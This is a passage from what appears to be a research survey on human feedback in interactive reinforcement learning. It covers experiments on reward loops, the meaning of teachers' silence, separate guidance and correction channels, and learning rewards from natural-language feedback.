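The remaining experiments used dogs that actually learned. Ho and colleagues ran three of these experiments with 180 people each, and each person trained one of six learning programs. Two programs treated rewards as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and the other four maximized the rewards they received. People managed to teach the whole task to the first two. They taught the other four to stay on the path, but those dogs often kept walking up and down it and never went in.

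The reward collectors were capable of learning the task. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house, and nothing for steps along the way, could train all six programs. The human teachers didn't find this solution. They did not reduce their praise when a dog exploited it, and they had less success with the programs that could plan ahead, which were better at finding the loop. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

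Altogether 737 people took part, a large number for this field, but all of them taught the same route across the same nine tiles. The experiments are also less directly relevant to separate channels than Sophie's Kitchen is. Praise for a correct step is evaluative feedback and is sent through a channel meant for it, but the learner treats the praise as reward to accumulate. A guidance button would not fix that, but a learning rule that treats scores as labels for moves might. Because people scored each move after it had finished, the experiments provide little evidence of how often they would have liked to comment on the next one.

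### What silence means

Under the reinforcement hypothesis, a learner should drop a behaviour once the rewards for it stop. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The praise stops after graduation, but the student goes on writing clearly because the student took the praise as information about good writing, and that information is still true.

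Silence during training is harder to interpret. It might mean approval, disapproval or a teacher who has looked away. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that the answer depends on the teacher's habits, and they set out a simple model of these. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. If the action seems right, the teacher says nothing with probability μ₊, and if it seems wrong, with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then:

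P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

If a teacher misjudges one action in twenty, and stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions that seem right and 90 per cent of those that seem wrong, silence will follow 14 per cent of right actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. For a learner that starts with even odds, one silence lowers the probability that its action was right to 14 per cent. If the teacher's two rates of silence were swapped, the same silence would raise that probability to 86 per cent.

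Loftin and colleagues studied people's training habits by asking volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats away. Every two seconds a rat appeared from one side of the screen, the dog ran in some direction, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of its wrong ones.

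| Trainer's habit | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to right and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly rewards right actions, ignores wrong ones | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes wrong actions, ignores right ones | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers used silence as a mild punishment in more than half of their sessions. But Loftin and colleagues recruited some of them from online dog-training communities, including one devoted to positive reinforcement, and many dog trainers deliberately reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. When the task was repeated with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the workers responded regularly to both right and wrong actions in 86 per cent of sessions. They also earned a bonus if the learner did well, so it isn't clear whether the people or the payment made the difference. These figures count sessions, and one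 person could contribute several. They also exclude sessions that the trainer abandoned, which may be why so few trainers appear inactive.

Since trainers' habits differ this much, Loftin and colleagues built a learner that estimates each trainer's habits during training. It uses situations where explicit feedback has already settled which action is right. If the trainer usually responds to right actions there and ignores wrong ones, then silence elsewhere probably means "wrong". In their user studies, learners that took habits into account needed less feedback than learners that treated feedback as numerical reward.

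In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) arrived at a different default for interpreting silence. They showed 26 people recordings of Pac-Man games and asked them to mark moves as correct or bad. People said nothing about roughly 30 per cent of the moves. A learner trained on these judgements did best when it counted silence as approval, even when the judgements came from people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism.

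The moves in the recordings were better than random ones, so a learner gained something from treating any recorded move as good, whatever the person watching had meant. Cederborg and colleagues tested this by marking every move "good" and then every move "bad", and "good" worked significantly better. They accept that the quality of the moves explains part of their result, so the result does not show that people usually mean silence as approval.

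Silence may also explain part of the positive bias in Sophie's Kitchen. A teacher who rewards right actions and ignores wrong ones will give mostly praise, even without being especially kind or trying to motivate anyone. In Ho's first dog experiment, people had to respond to each move before they could continue, including many bad ones. The scores they gave averaged −0.03, so they punished about as much as they praised. The bias towards praise therefore seems to depend on the task and on whether the teacher is free to say nothing, as users of chat systems usually are.

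### Scores that depend on the learner's record

Teachers also judge an action against what they have come to expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which introduced the COACH algorithm, tests this in an experiment. James MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing any green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

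Each dog behaved as described for two runs, then took the detour on the third. The researchers compared the scores that people gave the first step of the third run, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 among people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen an alright dog, and −10.8 among those who had seen a good dog. On average, the same step earned mild praise from the group that saw it as an improvement and criticism from the other two groups.

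Earlier researchers noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, perhaps only because the trainers get tired. Fatigue can't explain this result, because everyone scored the step at the same point in the session. But the instructions may have influenced it, since telling people that a dog is "bad" invites them to compare its next attempt with its last one.

The scores also don't fit the advantage formula very well. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than normal, so its advantage is zero, but people clearly marked it down. A good dog that takes the detour has become worse and should get the lowest score of all, but its average was slightly higher than the alright dog's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Plausibly, people compare an action with both the learner's past behaviour and the best available action, but nobody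 has measured how much weight they give each.

Old praise for the detour would therefore mislead a learner that treats scores as a fixed reward. COACH avoids this problem. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* reports that the original version of COACH can behave sub-optimally whether a teacher's scores express the policy they want, a reward or an advantage. The paper proposes a variant that converges in all three cases, so it is a safer choice when the designer doesn't know which of these a teacher's scores will express.

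### Do the controls and instructions produce the effect?

A sceptic could say that the behaviour in these experiments reflects the interfaces more than the people using them. If a game offers only a reward slider, people will try to use it for everything, and small changes in wording might change what they do.

The wording on the control seems to have little effect on whether people create loops. Ho and colleagues repeated their first dog experiment with 80 new people. Half used a physical slider, which ran from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a verbal one, which offered only scolding and praise. At least one loop appeared for 36 of the 40 people with the physical slider and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one. If people thought of biscuits as payment and praise as comment, the physical group should have created fewer loops. The paid trainers in Loftin's experiments also had much the same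 habits whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

An experiment by Cederborg and colleagues shows that a few sentences of instruction can remove most of the benefit of a teacher's feedback. Their 26 participants first judged some Pac-Man games with no guidance about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same games again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new. The researchers measured the quality of the judgements by the average score of a learner that used them over 1,000 games. On the harder of the two boards, a learner with no teacher scored 354. Judgements made without guidance about silence raised this to 413, and those from people who thought silence meant "could have done better" raised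 it to 410. Judgements from people who thought silence meant "no mistake" raised it only to 371. These people had also been told to mark a move as correct only if they were sure it was the best one, so they probably left out a lot of useful praise. Each group had only 13 people.

The instructions in Sophie's Kitchen discouraged guidance, and people gave it anyway, so the wording can't have created the wish to guide. But the clickable objects may well have made it easier to act on that wish. Explaining the learning rule to teachers and letting them practise might reduce overloading, but none of these experiments tested by how much.

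Another approach is to give people no controls and ask them how they would help. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots learning. One robot had to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each person saw an early, a middle and a late stage of each robot's training, and after every video said in their own words how they would help the robot learn better, if they could. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into five kinds of signal.

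| Signal | What someone proposed | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Reward the robot for turning towards the dirt | Evaluative feedback |
| Corrective advice | Slow the arm down and stop it moving sideways | Correction |
| Demonstration | Put the robot behind the box and push it backwards | Demonstration or guidance |
| Information sharing | Give the robot a map of the dirt and furniture | Advice in words |
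| Withholding | Leave everything alone once the robot starts to find the best route | None |

Some people chose to do nothing so that the robot could work things out alone or show what it had learned. In a log, this withholding would look exactly like inattention. It is neither approval nor disapproval, so it doesn't fit Loftin's model of silence either.

Many answers proposed changing the robot or its surroundings rather than sending it a message. People wanted to fit better sensors, rewrite the learning program or remove some of the vases. Hilpert and colleagues describe these people as acting like engineers or designers. Even a robot with all five channels would give them no way to make these changes.

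The study is only a partial answer to the sceptic. People still gave several kinds of message without a slider, so a reward control doesn't create the variety. But the participants first read a short introduction to this kind of robot learning, and asking how to "help" invites suggestions more than verdicts. One researcher did most of the sorting, although colleagues reviewed the categories and a workshop of 26 people checked the result. The categories closely resemble those already used in the field. Hilpert and colleagues take this as support for them, but a researcher who knows the field might also be inclined to find familiar categories. Some are debatable, since several "demonstrations" were routes described in words, which could equally count as guidance.

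The main caveat is that nobody in this study taught a robot. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because people who teach a live robot start adapting to its limitations, as Sophie's players did when they gave up on object rewards. The drawback is that participants could give the feedback they intended without the constraints of live teaching. They could spend several minutes writing a detailed correction for a robot in a video, while the trainers in Loftin's experiments had two seconds before the next rat appeared.

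## Experiments that add a second channel

If teachers use a score to ask for the next action, an obvious remedy is to give them a separate control for requests. Researchers have tried this with real teachers, and learning generally got faster, but the reason is less clear. A second control can keep requests out of the scores, which is the benefit of separation itself. It can also let the teacher send information that the learner could not receive before, and it often gives the teacher more time to respond. An experiment that changes all three at once can show that adding the control speeds up learning, but not which change is responsible.

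### A guidance control for Sophie

In the first version of Sophie's Kitchen, most players used rewards to point out what the robot should attend to next. In a follow-up, Thomaz and Breazeal gave players a direct way to do this. Dragging the mouse still sent a reward, and a right-click on an object now sent guidance. They changed Sophie's learning loop to match:

1. Before each action, Sophie waits 1.5 seconds. If the player clicks on an object in that time, the program stores it.
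2. If the program has stored an object, Sophie picks at random among the available actions that involve it. Otherwise Sophie chooses as before, favouring actions with high estimated values.
3. Sophie carries out the action, and the player can reward it.
4. Q-learning uses the reward to update the value of that action.

Guidance therefore never enters the value estimates. It only narrows down what Sophie tries next, and Q-learning treats the result like any other experience.

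Suppose Sophie has six available actions, all with a value of zero, and two of them involve the bowl. The player wants Sophie to pick up the bowl. Without guidance the chance of this is one in six, and clicking on the bowl raises it to one in two. In the old version, a +1 meant to encourage this would have left the chance at one in six and raised the value of Sophie's previous action. In the new version the previous action keeps its value, and the player can give the +1 when Sophie picks up the bowl.

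An expert trained Sophie 20 times to estimate the best case, using guidance in some sessions and rewards alone in others. Thomaz and Breazeal then compared 11 ordinary players who could give guidance with 17 who could not.

| Average per training session | Expert, rewards only | Expert, with guidance | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
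| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |

Guidance cut the number of actions by 39 per cent for the expert and by 55 per cent for the ordinary players. Someone who knows how Sophie learns has no reason to send requests as rewards, so most of the expert's reduction must come from the information in the clicks rather than from cleaner scores. Cleaner scores may have contributed to the ordinary players' larger reduction, but beginners also had more wasted actions to eliminate.

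Ordinary players had fewer failures in total with guidance because their training was shorter, not because each attempt was safer. On these averages, 66 per cent of their trials failed without guidance and 81 per cent failed with it, and failures per hundred actions rose from 2.3 to 3.2. Failures probably cluster early in training, so they make up more of a short session. The counts also leave out the 1.5-second pause before each action, which adds up to more than nine minutes over 368 actions.

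Thomaz and Breazeal recruited the 11 people who played the version with guidance separately, instead of assigning players to the two versions at random. Differences between the groups seem unlikely to explain all of the halving in the number of trials, but they could have made the effect of guidance look bigger or smaller than it was.

*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) tested the same method on a physical humanoid robot that learned to drop objects into cups. According to Suay's later thesis (2016), one expert taught the robot with and without guidance, in a small and a large state space, three times in each of the four conditions. Guidance reduced both the training time and the number of states the robot explored, and it helped more in the large state space. This is to be expected because random exploration takes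 longer as the number of states grows, while clicking on the right object takes the same effort.

With guidance, the expert also stepped back earlier in training and gave more positive rewards. The amount of praise therefore cannot show how much overloading remains. A guidance control should reduce praise if some of it consists of disguised requests, but guidance also leads the robot to do more that deserves praise.

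Twelve sessions with one expert show that the method can work with real cameras and motors, but they don't show how it would suit other teachers. In a separate study, Suay had inexperienced people teach a robot with this method and two others, and concluded that reinforcement learning had high potential but poor usability because it learned slowly.

### Recommendations and verdicts

Sophie's players had guidance as a second control, whereas Bignold and colleagues compared two groups that could each send only one kind of message. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped a simulated car out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The best rule is to accelerate in the direction of travel, which the researchers explained to everyone beforehand.

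Ten students could say yes or no to the car's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten could recommend that it accelerate left or right, and the car obeyed. Both groups had two keys and about half a second per step, but a recommendation gave the learner more information. It picked one of the car's three options (accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate), while a "no" only ruled one out.

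The students who gave recommendations intervened in more than twice as many steps as those who gave verdicts, and their messages were almost twice as accurate. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the verdicts were right at most slightly more than half the time, about as often as random yes-or-no answers would be.

Bignold and colleagues think the main reason was lateness. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. A late verdict is applied to a different action from the one the person judged, and an untrained car chooses its actions almost at random. Recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which supports the explanation for recommendations. The verdicts' mistakes showed no clear pattern.

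Overloading could have contributed too. A student who pressed "yes" to encourage the next action would also have attached a verdict to the wrong action. About 66 per cent of the verdicts were positive, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a general preference for commenting on good moves. The experiment did not record what the students meant by each press.

The difference in accuracy is large enough to trust even with 20 people. The evidence that recommendations made people more willing to help is weaker. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues raised the limit to 0.1146 because of their small sample, and this is exactly the p-value for one of their results, the students' rating of how well the car followed their advice. The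 difference in the number of steps with advice meets the usual standard (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of available steps with advice, which accounts for sessions of different lengths, does not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues did not set out to measure which group's car learned faster.

Koert and colleagues measured how quickly a robot learned from people in two feedback modes. The robot had to add lemon juice and sugar to a bowl and leave out the chocolate. In one mode, people could reject the action the robot announced or suggest another. In the other, they could reject the action, or let it happen and then rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Twenty people, most of them new to robots, each trained the robot for ten attempts in each mode, with the modes in random order.

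Without a teacher, the robot needed a median of 111 attempts to reach 80 per cent of the maximum reward. With suggestions it needed 5, and with ratings 5.5. These medians exclude one person in the suggestion mode and two in the rating mode whose robots never reached that level. The difference in attempts between the two modes was not statistically significant, although a suggestion carries more information than a rating. Suggestions were clearly faster, with ten attempts taking a median of about 17 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for ratings.

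Much of this is explained by how people used the reject button. Koert and colleagues included it to prevent disasters, but in the rating mode most people rejected every proposal until the robot announced the action they wanted, then gave that action a thumbs-up. If a robot has five actions and proposes them in random order without repeating any, it takes two rejections on average to reach a particular one. A series of rejections can therefore convey the same choice as a suggestion, but more slowly. Part of the time difference also came from the interface. In the suggestion mode, people had ten seconds to respond to each proposal. In the rating mode, they had five seconds before each action and up to ten after it.

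People still overloaded the controls when rating and rejecting were separate. They wanted to name the next action and, with no control for that, used the reject button. The number of channels may therefore matter less than whether one of them fits the message people most want to send. Eighteen of the 20 participants said the mode with suggestions let them communicate best.

People also used the thumbs to send other messages. Some rated how well the robot had gripped an object, not whether picking it up was the right decision. One person gave a thumbs-down to the correct action whenever the robot had proposed something else first, and that robot had trouble learning because suggestions, rejections and thumbs all changed the same table of advice. A suggestion or thumbs-up added 1 to an action's score, and a rejection or thumbs-down subtracted 1. If someone rejects two wrong actions and then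 gives a thumbs-down to the right one for being late, all three end up at −1. The robot then rates any action it has not yet proposed, which is still at 0, above the right one.

### Learning from marks on a recording

The timing problems in these experiments arise because people have to respond while the learner is acting. *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) avoided these problems by alternating practice with critique. Its learner controlled five soldiers fighting five enemies in a strategy game that moved too fast for live feedback. After watching a battle, the user could scroll through the recording and mark any action available to a soldier as good or bad. The learner then practised alone, using these marks as additional data.

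Users could mark both the action a soldier took and the alternatives it did not take. A "bad" mark on the chosen action was a critique, and a "good" mark on an alternative was a correction, so users could give both kinds of feedback with the same two labels without confusion. Each mark applied to a particular action at a particular moment, so the learner did not have to infer what the mark referred to.

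The learner combined the two sources by looking for the policy with the highest value of

J = λU − (1 − λ)L

Here U is the reward the policy would earn, as estimated from the practice battles, and L measures how much the policy disagrees with the user's marks. With λ at 1 the learner uses only practice, and with λ at 0 it uses only the marks. After each critique session, the learner tried 11 values of λ, tested the resulting policies and kept the best one. If a user's marks were misleading, the learner could discover this through practice and give them less weight. It treated unmarked actions as equally likely to be good or bad.

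Judah and colleagues recruited ten users, six of whom had a background in computer science. Each user spent 30 minutes teaching a system that learned only from marks and 60 minutes teaching one that also practised. The extra time was meant to let users give about as many marks to both systems, because they had to wait three to seven minutes during each practice session. The comparison shows what practice adds to critique, but not what critique adds to a simple score, because no group gave only scores.

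The researchers also replayed four users' marks to fresh learners, using the best and worst performers on each of two battle maps. On one map, practice alone raised the learner's average result from −231 to −79 over 100 battles and never produced a winning policy. Half of one user's marks, about 17, gave a result of −33 without practice. Adding 100 practice battles to the same marks raised the result to 99, so a small amount of this user's critique improved what the learner achieved with practice. Users had provided between 33 and 115 marks, and results varied with the number and quality of the marks.

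Reviewing a recording gives people time to be accurate, but it delays the learner's response. Koert and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people may become annoyed when a learner does not react directly to their feedback.

### Six extra controls

The 2025 study by Beierling and colleagues added the most channels. In it, a robot arm learned to hit a minigolf ball into a hole. The robot made 40 pairs of attempts. After each pair, a basic group of 15 people could mark the first attempt, the second, both or neither as preferred. Another 18 people, assigned at random, could do this and also use six other controls. They could mark an attempt as guidance or as something to avoid, move the arm by hand to demonstrate a swing, adjust the robot's speed or how much it varied its movements, and save an attempt to return to later.

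Out of 80 attempts, the robot hit the hole a median of 5 times in the basic group and 26.5 times in the group with extra controls. The first success came after an average of 35 attempts in the basic group and 18 in the other, but with groups this size, that difference could be due to chance. People with the extra controls also rated their satisfaction higher, at an average of 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

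Because people were randomly assigned to screens, this is stronger evidence that extra controls helped than the comparison in Sophie's Kitchen. But some of the controls changed the robot's behavior directly, as well as sending messages. The speed slider set how fast the robot moved, so the learning algorithm did not have to discover the right speed. A person who saw the ball stop short could make the robot swing faster, while people in the basic group could only prefer attempts that happened to hit the ball harder.

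The usage data support the same conclusion. Higher speed was modestly associated with more hits (rank correlation 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1). So was less variation between movements (−0.21 between variation and hits), but people may have turned down the variation because the robot was already succeeding. Guidance had no measurable association with hits (−0.03), although people ranked it among their favourite controls.

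Unlike Sophie's guidance control, this button only marked attempts the robot had already made. The learner scored a preferred attempt at 100 and a guidance attempt at 150, and it reduced the influence of earlier attempts more sharply after guidance. The button therefore acted as a stronger form of praise. The result does not show that guidance was useless, because the correlation compared use and success attempt by attempt, while the button's effect would appear mainly in later attempts.

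### Separation or added information

In each of these comparisons, something besides the separation of messages also changed.

| Study | What people could do | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie's Kitchen, second version | Reward, or reward and guide | The learner received more information, and the groups were recruited separately |
| Suay and Chernova | Reward, or reward and guide | The learner received more information; one expert did all the teaching |
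| Bignold and colleagues | Judge or recommend | The kind of message and the learning rule; nobody had both controls |
| Koert and colleagues | Reject and suggest, or reject and rate | The information in each message and the time allowed for it |
| Judah and colleagues | Mark actions, with or without practice by the learner | Practice and session length; both groups had the same controls |
| Beierling and colleagues | State preferences, or state preferences and use six more controls | The learner received more information, and people could adjust the robot directly |

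The best evidence for practical design comes from comparisons in which people did the same task with different sets of controls. Guidance may work because it cleans up the scores or because it identifies the right object, and the difference may not matter to someone building a robot unless the extra information is available in another way. In the first version of Sophie's Kitchen, for example, the learning rule ignored which object a player had attached a reward to. A rule that treated a reward on an unused bowl as a request to use the bowl might have produced some of the later improvement without any new control.

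A more direct test of separation would be to give teachers both a score and a guidance control, but have the learner ignore the guidance. If that learner still did better than one whose teachers had only a score, the improvement would have to come from cleaner scores. However, people may notice that the guidance has no effect and go back to sending requests as rewards, much as Sophie's original players gave up on object rewards. Researchers could avoid this by letting the guidance work during training, then training a fresh learner on the scores alone. This comparison would also be imperfect, because guided robots visit different states and receive scores for different actions.

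An experiment could also hold information constant by having both groups send the same two messages, "that was good" and "use this object next". One group would have a separate control for each message. The other would have one control for both, and the learner would have to infer from timing which message was meant. Any difference would then reflect how well people and the learner kept the messages apart. Measuring total time as well as the number of actions would show whether the second control was worth operating.

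### Attention and mistakes

A teacher with more controls also has more to attend to, and may neglect one control while using another. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, studied this with 13 people who each did three versions of a task in random order. A simulated robot bent and straightened its right arm, and its left arm had to learn to mirror the movement. In one version, people controlled the robot by flexing or relaxing their wrist while a band on their right forearm measured muscle activity. In another, they gave rewards and punishments on a keyboard with their left hand while a program supplied the muscle signals. In the third, they did both.

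People tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quality of their muscle signals did not fall significantly either, although it appeared to vary more. Some people did noticeably worse with both tasks than with one, and several said it was hard to concentrate on both. With 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

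Feedback dropped most when the robot's right arm changed position and people had to adjust their wrist, and it resumed once the movement had settled. This matters more than the total would suggest, because the left arm has to change what it is doing during these transitions, and a learner would instead get most of its feedback about holding still.

The lapses did little harm in this task because the robot also received an automatic reward on every step, based on how closely its arms matched. The learner reached a similar level of accuracy in all three versions, including the one without human feedback. In a task without an automatic reward, Mathewson and Pilarski's participants might have given the learner too little feedback to learn from. The experiment also required people to use both controls, so it does not show what happens when a teacher has several controls but can ignore most of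 them.

In the minigolf study, people ignored some of the channels. Only two people completed a demonstration, although the screen had a prominent button for it at the bottom. Several others pressed the button but stopped before moving the arm. Beierling and colleagues suggest that demonstration seemed too much effort, that people did not see its value, or that the robot intimidated them. People also marked some attempts as corrections even though those attempts had brought the robot closer to its goal. The system removed a correction mark if the user marked the same attempt as guidance, but it did not check whether a mark made sense.

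People rated most of the minigolf controls as fairly easy to use, but the researchers asked about each control separately and did not measure the mental effort of using them all together. Koert and colleagues noticed that some people became bored and distracted when they had fewer controls and could only reject and rate, although one person liked that mode because it required less active thinking.

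Some mistakes happen because the teacher does not know the right answer, whatever the controls. Koert and colleagues tested this with a second task in which the same 20 people taught the robot to sort objects into two boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which the robot could sense but the people could not see. The objects also differed in colour, which was irrelevant but looked like a plausible basis for sorting. People could still help by teaching the robot to approach an object and pick it up. With their help, the robot mastered the task after a median of 11 or 12 attempts, depending on the mode, compared with 16.5 without a teacher.

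For the first seven attempts, the robot accepted whatever people told it. After that, it became more and more likely to question a suggestion that conflicted with what it had learned and to propose an alternative. The person could accept the alternative or insist. The researchers set the robot's "self-confidence" to rise on a fixed schedule, so it did not measure how reliable the robot's knowledge was.

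Only eight of the 20 people accepted all of the robot's objections. Six refused more than 60 per cent of them, including one who refused them all. Some people rejected an objection once or twice to see whether the robot had been right, and trusted it afterwards. Others asked for reasons, or wanted to know whether the robot could see colours or feel weight. One wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". In the mode with suggestions, a person who kept insisting could make the robot put objects in the wrong box even after it had learned the correct rule.

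## Experiments with language and demonstration

Some people reject a robot's proposals until it announces the right action, because they have no way to name that action. Language lets them name it, and a learner that can sort sentences into evaluation, advice, correction and veto may get some of the benefit of separate channels from a single text box. Demonstrations also convey more than scores do, but the learner has to infer the reasons behind them.

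In most of the experiments below, the researchers gave the teacher a goal and hid it from the learner, so they could directly measure how closely the learner's behavior matched the teacher's intent.

### What people say when they can say anything

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game as teacher and learner. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see the values, which depended on shape and colour. After each round, the teacher could send any number of chat messages. The researchers used a classifier to sort the messages into three types.

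| Type | Example from the game | Share of rounds | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% | Evaluative feedback |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | Advice in words |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | Correction |

Teachers tended to describe the valuable shapes in early rounds and to switch to praise as the learner's score rose, so most of the praise came when the learner had the least left to learn. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing the shapes.

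People kept evaluating even though they could have written anything, so a text box does not make evaluative feedback redundant. The low share of corrections is less informative because, as Sumers and colleagues point out, an ideal route is harder to put into words than a valuable shape. Each round also had a new layout, so telling the learner where it should have gone in the last one was of little use. Teachers could write only between rounds, so they could not guide a move in progress.

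### From a sentence to a reward

Sumers and colleagues then built artificial learners for the same game. The simplest one handles a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks and gives each piece a sentiment score, ζ, between −30 and 30.
2. It classifies the piece as evaluative, imperative or descriptive.
3. It works out which shapes the piece is about. For an evaluation, these are the shapes the learner has just collected. For an imperative, they are the shapes in the corner the teacher mentioned, and for a description, the shapes the teacher named.
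4. It adjusts its estimates of what those shapes are worth to fit the sentiment.

For the first message, when the learner is equally unsure about every kind of shape, the adjustment is:

w ← w + v f (ζ − f·w) / (v f·f + ½)

Here w lists the estimated value of each kind of shape, with all estimates starting at zero, and f lists the share of the message that concerns each kind. The learner's initial uncertainty, v, is 25, and the ½ allows for noise in the sentiment score.

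Suppose the learner has just collected nothing but yellow squares, while the top left corner held three pink circles and two blue squares. The teacher writes "Top left would have been better", which the software scores at +17. If the learner classifies this as an imperative, f is 0.6 for pink circles and 0.4 for blue squares. The estimate for pink circles rises to 18.9 and the estimate for blue squares to 12.6. If it classifies the sentence as an evaluation, f is 1 for yellow squares, and their estimate rises to 16.7. The learner will then go looking for more yellow squares, although the teacher was complaining about them. (These estimates are above the ten-point maximum because the sentiment scale goes up to 30, but the learner only uses them to compare routes.)

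Even with the right classification, some ambiguity remains. The teacher may have liked the corner only for its pink circles, but the blue squares get part of the credit. The teacher could have avoided this by saying "Pink circles are good."

A second, "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher mentions something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", the learner assumes the teacher likes it. It also assumes that whatever the teacher leaves out is not worth collecting, so it lowers its estimates for those things. The third learner is a small neural network that the researchers trained on the human pairs' games, without giving it the three types. They tested all three learners with 148 new teachers and on messages saved from the human pairs. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

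| Learner | Saved messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner clearly beat the other two and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The comparison with humans is rough because the human pairs came from a different recruitment service. The benefit of a live teacher grew over the rounds, presumably because the teacher could respond to what the learner was still getting wrong.

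In another test, Sumers and colleagues compared the message types by giving the pragmatic learner messages of a single type, drawn at random from the human games, and measuring its score on 100 new layouts. It scored 58.2 per cent with descriptions, 50.4 per cent with evaluations and 31.7 per cent with imperatives. A mixture of all three gave 52.5 per cent. Descriptions were therefore the best guide to the teacher's preferences in situations the teacher had never commented on. This result depends partly on the learner, since the pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. The neural network often misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

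### Instructions and descriptions

Corrections did badly in that test partly because they referred to particular places, and instructions about what to do next have the same limitation. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when a helpful speaker should give an instruction and when a description would be better.

In their example, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern (spotted 1, plain 0, striped −1). Each patch has three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, and a description gives the value of one colour or pattern. The guide can see only the first patch. If the tourist will visit H patches, the average reward per patch is:

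(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in a later patch

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a plain blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). If the tourist follows the guide's message and otherwise picks at random, the expected rewards are:

| Message | This patch | A later patch | Average over 4 patches | Average over 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
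| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −1.33 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The instruction works in the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The fact about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best message for a long trip. The fact about blue works as well as the instruction in the first patch because it happens to rule out both bad choices. When a patch has many mushrooms, a single fact is less likely to identify the best one, so instructions have a clearer advantage for the immediate choice.

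The researchers then asked people to play the guide. The 99 participants who passed the attention checks each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. They mostly chose instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for those who would go on to visit more. All but three participants used both kinds of message.

A learner can use the type of message as evidence of how far to generalise. "Pick the spotted red one" may mean only that this mushroom is the best of three, in which case a learner would be wrong to conclude that red mushrooms are good. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that considers how many patches the guide had in mind. It treats an instruction as evidence that the guide was thinking mainly of the current patch, and a description as evidence of a more general lesson. Using the participants' messages, this learner earned an average of 0.94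 per later patch, out of a possible 1.75, compared with 0.79 for a learner that took every message literally and 0.83 and 0.91 for two others that assumed a fixed number of patches. Most of the improvement over literal reading came from instructions, whose literal meaning gives the least information about future patches.

The messages also reduced the points lost to trial and error. Over 25 picks, a learner with no advice lost 12.14 points compared with always choosing the best mushroom. A learner that started from the guide's message and inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking lost 9.55.

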